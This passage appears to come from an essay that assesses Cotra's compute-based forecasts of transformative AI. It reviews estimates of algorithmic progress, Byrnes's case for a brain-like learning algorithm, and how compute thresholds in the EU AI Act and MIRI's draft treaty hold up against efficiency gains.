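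Cotra had warned that algorithmic progress was the part of the model she had researched least. Her main source, a study of image recognition, found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a program from 2012, had fallen 44-fold in seven years, or by a factor of about 1.7 a year. Even that rate would have been much too slow, and Cotra lowered it further, reasoning that researchers improve faster on narrow, well-defined tests than they would on something as broad as transformative AI. Alexander thinks she should have raised it instead, because by 2019 researchers had already found the easy improvements for a task like AlexNet's and had far more left to find at the frontier.

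All of this concerns how quickly developers approach the requirement. Nobody has tested the requirement itself, because nobody has built an AGI. Alexander argues that recent models rule out the short-horizon anchor, since they can already do most tasks that take a person seconds and are still not AGI. He seems to confuse METR's time horizon with Cotra's horizon length, which is how long a model waits for feedback during training. A model that learned mostly by predicting the next word may still be able to work for a day. The short-horizon anchor predicts transformative AI at around 10^31 FLOP with 2020 methods, and by the conversion above, no known model has used that much.

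Some readers thought Alexander was too generous, objecting that the forecast missed the kind of surprise Yudkowsky had predicted. Reasoning models brought a large gain in ability while training computation was growing more slowly between GPT generations. GPT-5 probably used less than ten times as much as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had used about a hundred times as much as the one before. Alexander acknowledges a change of pace around 2024 but doesn't think it was big enough to count as a new paradigm. Others defended Cotra, arguing that having a model think for longer soon costs more than hiring a person, so it can't replace larger training runs for long.

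A more basic objection is that multiplying several rough guesses works well only if each is about right. With five factors, each off by about a factor of two in a random direction, the product will typically be off by a factor of less than five. But if one factor has no connection with reality, the product will be unreliable however good the others are, and averaging over several anchors doesn't help if the same kind of reasoning produced them all. On this view, the nematodes in the evolution anchor should have been a warning about the rest. The objection seems right about the requirement but too harsh about the trends, two of which Cotra forecast well.

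David Schneider-Joseph, a commenter whom Alexander quotes in *Open Thread 422*, found a narrower problem in Cotra's comparison of human inventions with their natural counterparts. Most of the examples, such as dialysis machines and kidneys or solar panels and leaves, have nothing to do with the state of machine learning in 2020. They would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040, although learning algorithms changed enormously between 2000 and 2020. Since the model lets the requirement fall steadily from its 2020 value, an error in that value changes the requirement in every later year by the same factor. Alexander found the point interesting and asked whether everyone had missed it.

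### How fast does the requirement fall?

A floor for a particular year's methods is useful only while those methods are the best ones. Suppose someone proved that no method known in 2020 could produce a certain ability with less than 10^25 FLOP. If efficiency triples each year, 4 × 10^22 FLOP would be enough by 2025, though the proof would still be correct. How quickly such a floor becomes irrelevant depends on the rate of algorithmic progress, which is hard to measure.

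In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) used test results from more than 200 language models to estimate how much the computation needed to predict text with a given accuracy had fallen. They estimated that it fell by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023, or a factor of 2.5 a year.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which inventions produced the 22,000-fold saving in computation. They trained small models with and without particular improvements and measured how much more computation the older designs needed to predict text as well as the newer ones. The improvements they tested saved less than a factor of 10 in all. With the others they found in the literature, the total was still below 100.

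Most of the missing progress seems to depend on size. The largest single step was the move from LSTMs, networks that read a text one word at a time, to transformers, which process all the words together and underlie nearly all current language models. Gundlach and colleagues found that an LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as a transformer to reach a fairly lenient level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a stricter one. They extrapolate that the factor was about 77 for the larger models of 2017. A developer who switched to transformers once and then only trained bigger models would therefore appear to make algorithmic progress every year when compared with an LSTM, but none when compared with an earlier transformer. With such effects included, Gundlach and colleagues can explain a gain of about 3,360-fold. The transformer and a better balance between model size and the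 amount of training data make up 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

The computation needed to reach the abilities of a very large model has probably fallen much faster than that needed to reach a small model's. But the experiments behind this estimate used models with fewer than 30 million parameters, so the figures for large models are extrapolations.

In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, Whitfill (2025) questions whether the rate of algorithmic progress can be estimated from past models at all. Companies choose how much computation and data to use after seeing how good their algorithms are. If those with better algorithms tend to use less data, a statistical analysis will underestimate the benefit of data and attribute too much of the improvement to time. If they tend to use more, the error is reversed. In one simulation with a true rate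 of 45% a year and a moderate correlation between algorithm quality and data, the estimate was 93% when better algorithms went with less data and 16.5% when they went with more.

Some evidence suggests that the rate of progress has been overestimated. More data helps much more in controlled experiments, where the exponent is about 0.37, than in the analysis by Ho and colleagues, where it is about 0.04. From this gap Whitfill derives a first guess that the rate is overstated about ninefold, but warns that the exponents could differ for many other reasons. Taken literally, the guess would shrink the 22,000-fold gain to about threefold, which is hard to believe because the transformer alone produced a larger gain in controlled experiments.

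Tracking the smallest model that reaches a fixed score avoids some of these problems. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* did this for a score of 60% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. The smallest such model was Google's PaLM in 2022, with 540 billion parameters, and Microsoft's Phi-3-mini in 2024, with 3.8 billion. PaLM trained on 780 billion tokens and Phi-3-mini on 3.3 trillion, so by the formula 6 × N × D the computation fell from 2.5 × 10^24 to 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, a factor of about 34 in two years. But some of Phi-3-mini's training text came from larger language models, and the smaller total excludes the computation that went into those models. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a comment in an online debate about algorithmic progress, gives an example without that complication. It compares three families of models, the earliest from 2021,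 and finds a more than tenfold reduction in computation on HellaSwag, a test of common sense.

These measurements give different rates, but all of them show the requirement falling. They cover only improvements that researchers have already found, so they cannot show how much further the requirement could fall.

### A brain-like algorithm

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks the compute needed for AGI could fall very far. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he considers a human-level AGI whose designers know the right algorithm and have had a few years to refine it. He gives a 75% probability that a single high-end gaming computer from January 2023 could run it at human speed. The graphics card in such a computer performs about 10^14 FLOP/s. At that speed, 32 years of learning would take about 10^23 FLOP, roughly what OpenAI used to train GPT-3.

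Byrnes argues that large parts of the brain, including the cortex, start with almost no useful content and acquire it through a fairly uniform learning algorithm, while a smaller inborn part supplies drives such as hunger and curiosity. This lets people learn subjects that evolution could not have prepared them for, such as physics or programming, from far less text than a language model needs. An algorithm that learns this efficiently therefore exists, and Byrnes believes that language models don't use it. In *Foom & Doom* (2025) he suggests that once researchers find it, they may need very little further work or computation to get from an unimpressive prototype to an AI far more capable than people.

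One objection is that 10^14 FLOP/s is near the bottom of Carlsmith's range for matching a brain. At the top of the range, a lifetime of learning takes 10^26 FLOP, as much as a large training run in 2025. Getting from GPT-6 Astra's 10^27 FLOP to 10^23 would also take a 10,000-fold saving at a small scale, where Gundlach and colleagues could find less than a 100-fold saving from over a decade of algorithmic progress. Byrnes could reply that those improvements all belong to one family of methods, and that a new kind of algorithm need not follow the old trend.

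A more serious problem is that Byrnes's estimate, like the lifetime figure, leaves out the work of finding the algorithm. If only certain inborn drives lead a child to learn the right things, researchers might need an enormous number of experiments to find those drives. Van Rooij and colleagues would call the search for human-like thought intractable, but their theorem doesn't cover engineers who can study the brain.

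Nobody has yet built a brain-like system that learns as people do, and 10^23 FLOP remains a guess. It still casts doubt on any proposed floor above that amount, because defending such a floor would require an argument that no such algorithm exists or that no one will find it.

### Training caps need a floor

Some laws and proposals use training computation to decide which AI models need special treatment. The European Union's AI Act imposes additional duties above a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and Epoch AI had identified 33 models above it by about mid-2025. The first known model above 10^26 FLOP was Grok 3, in February 2025. Epoch AI projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. A fixed threshold applies to more models as budgets grow, while better algorithms allow increasingly capable models to stay below it.

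This is a nuisance for a threshold that triggers paperwork, but a much bigger problem for a cap meant to prevent a catastrophe. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, about a twentieth of GPT-4's, and require supervision of runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Governments would also have to register and monitor any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, a leading GPU of 2023. Sixteen H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s at most, so a hidden cluster just below the limit would need two years at full speed to reach 10^24 FLOP.

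The cap happens to equal the estimated computation in one human lifetime. It reflects a judgement that methods known today will not produce anything dangerous with that little computation. It can't come from a floor on what AGI requires, because by Byrnes's figures someone with the right algorithm could train a human-level AGI with a tenth of the permitted amount.

The draft would address algorithmic progress by letting the treaty's technical body change the thresholds and by banning research that brings superintelligence closer or makes violations harder to detect, including work on more efficient training. The ban matters at least as much as the cap. GPT-6 Astra used nearly 1,000 times as much computation as the cap allows. If training efficiency tripled every year, developers could match GPT-6 Astra within the cap in a little over six years. If efficiency grew by a factor of 1.3 a year,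 as Cotra expected, they would need 26 years.

The findings of Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the cap itself would slow progress. If the largest efficiency gains appear only in large training runs, developers barred from training large models can't benefit from them and would have trouble discovering new ones. But a treaty can't remove what researchers have learned since 2020. Developers could also train small models on text generated by existing large ones, as Microsoft did with Phi-3-mini. A count of new computation would then leave out most of what went into the result.

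Lowering the thresholds over time would help against gradual improvement, which inspectors can measure on small models and anticipate. It would not help much against the kind of discovery Byrnes expects, because the technical body would learn how low the cap should have been only after someone found the algorithm. Cutting the cap to 10^22 FLOP in advance would give more protection, but it would also ban many harmless models, and nobody could prove that 10^22 is low enough.
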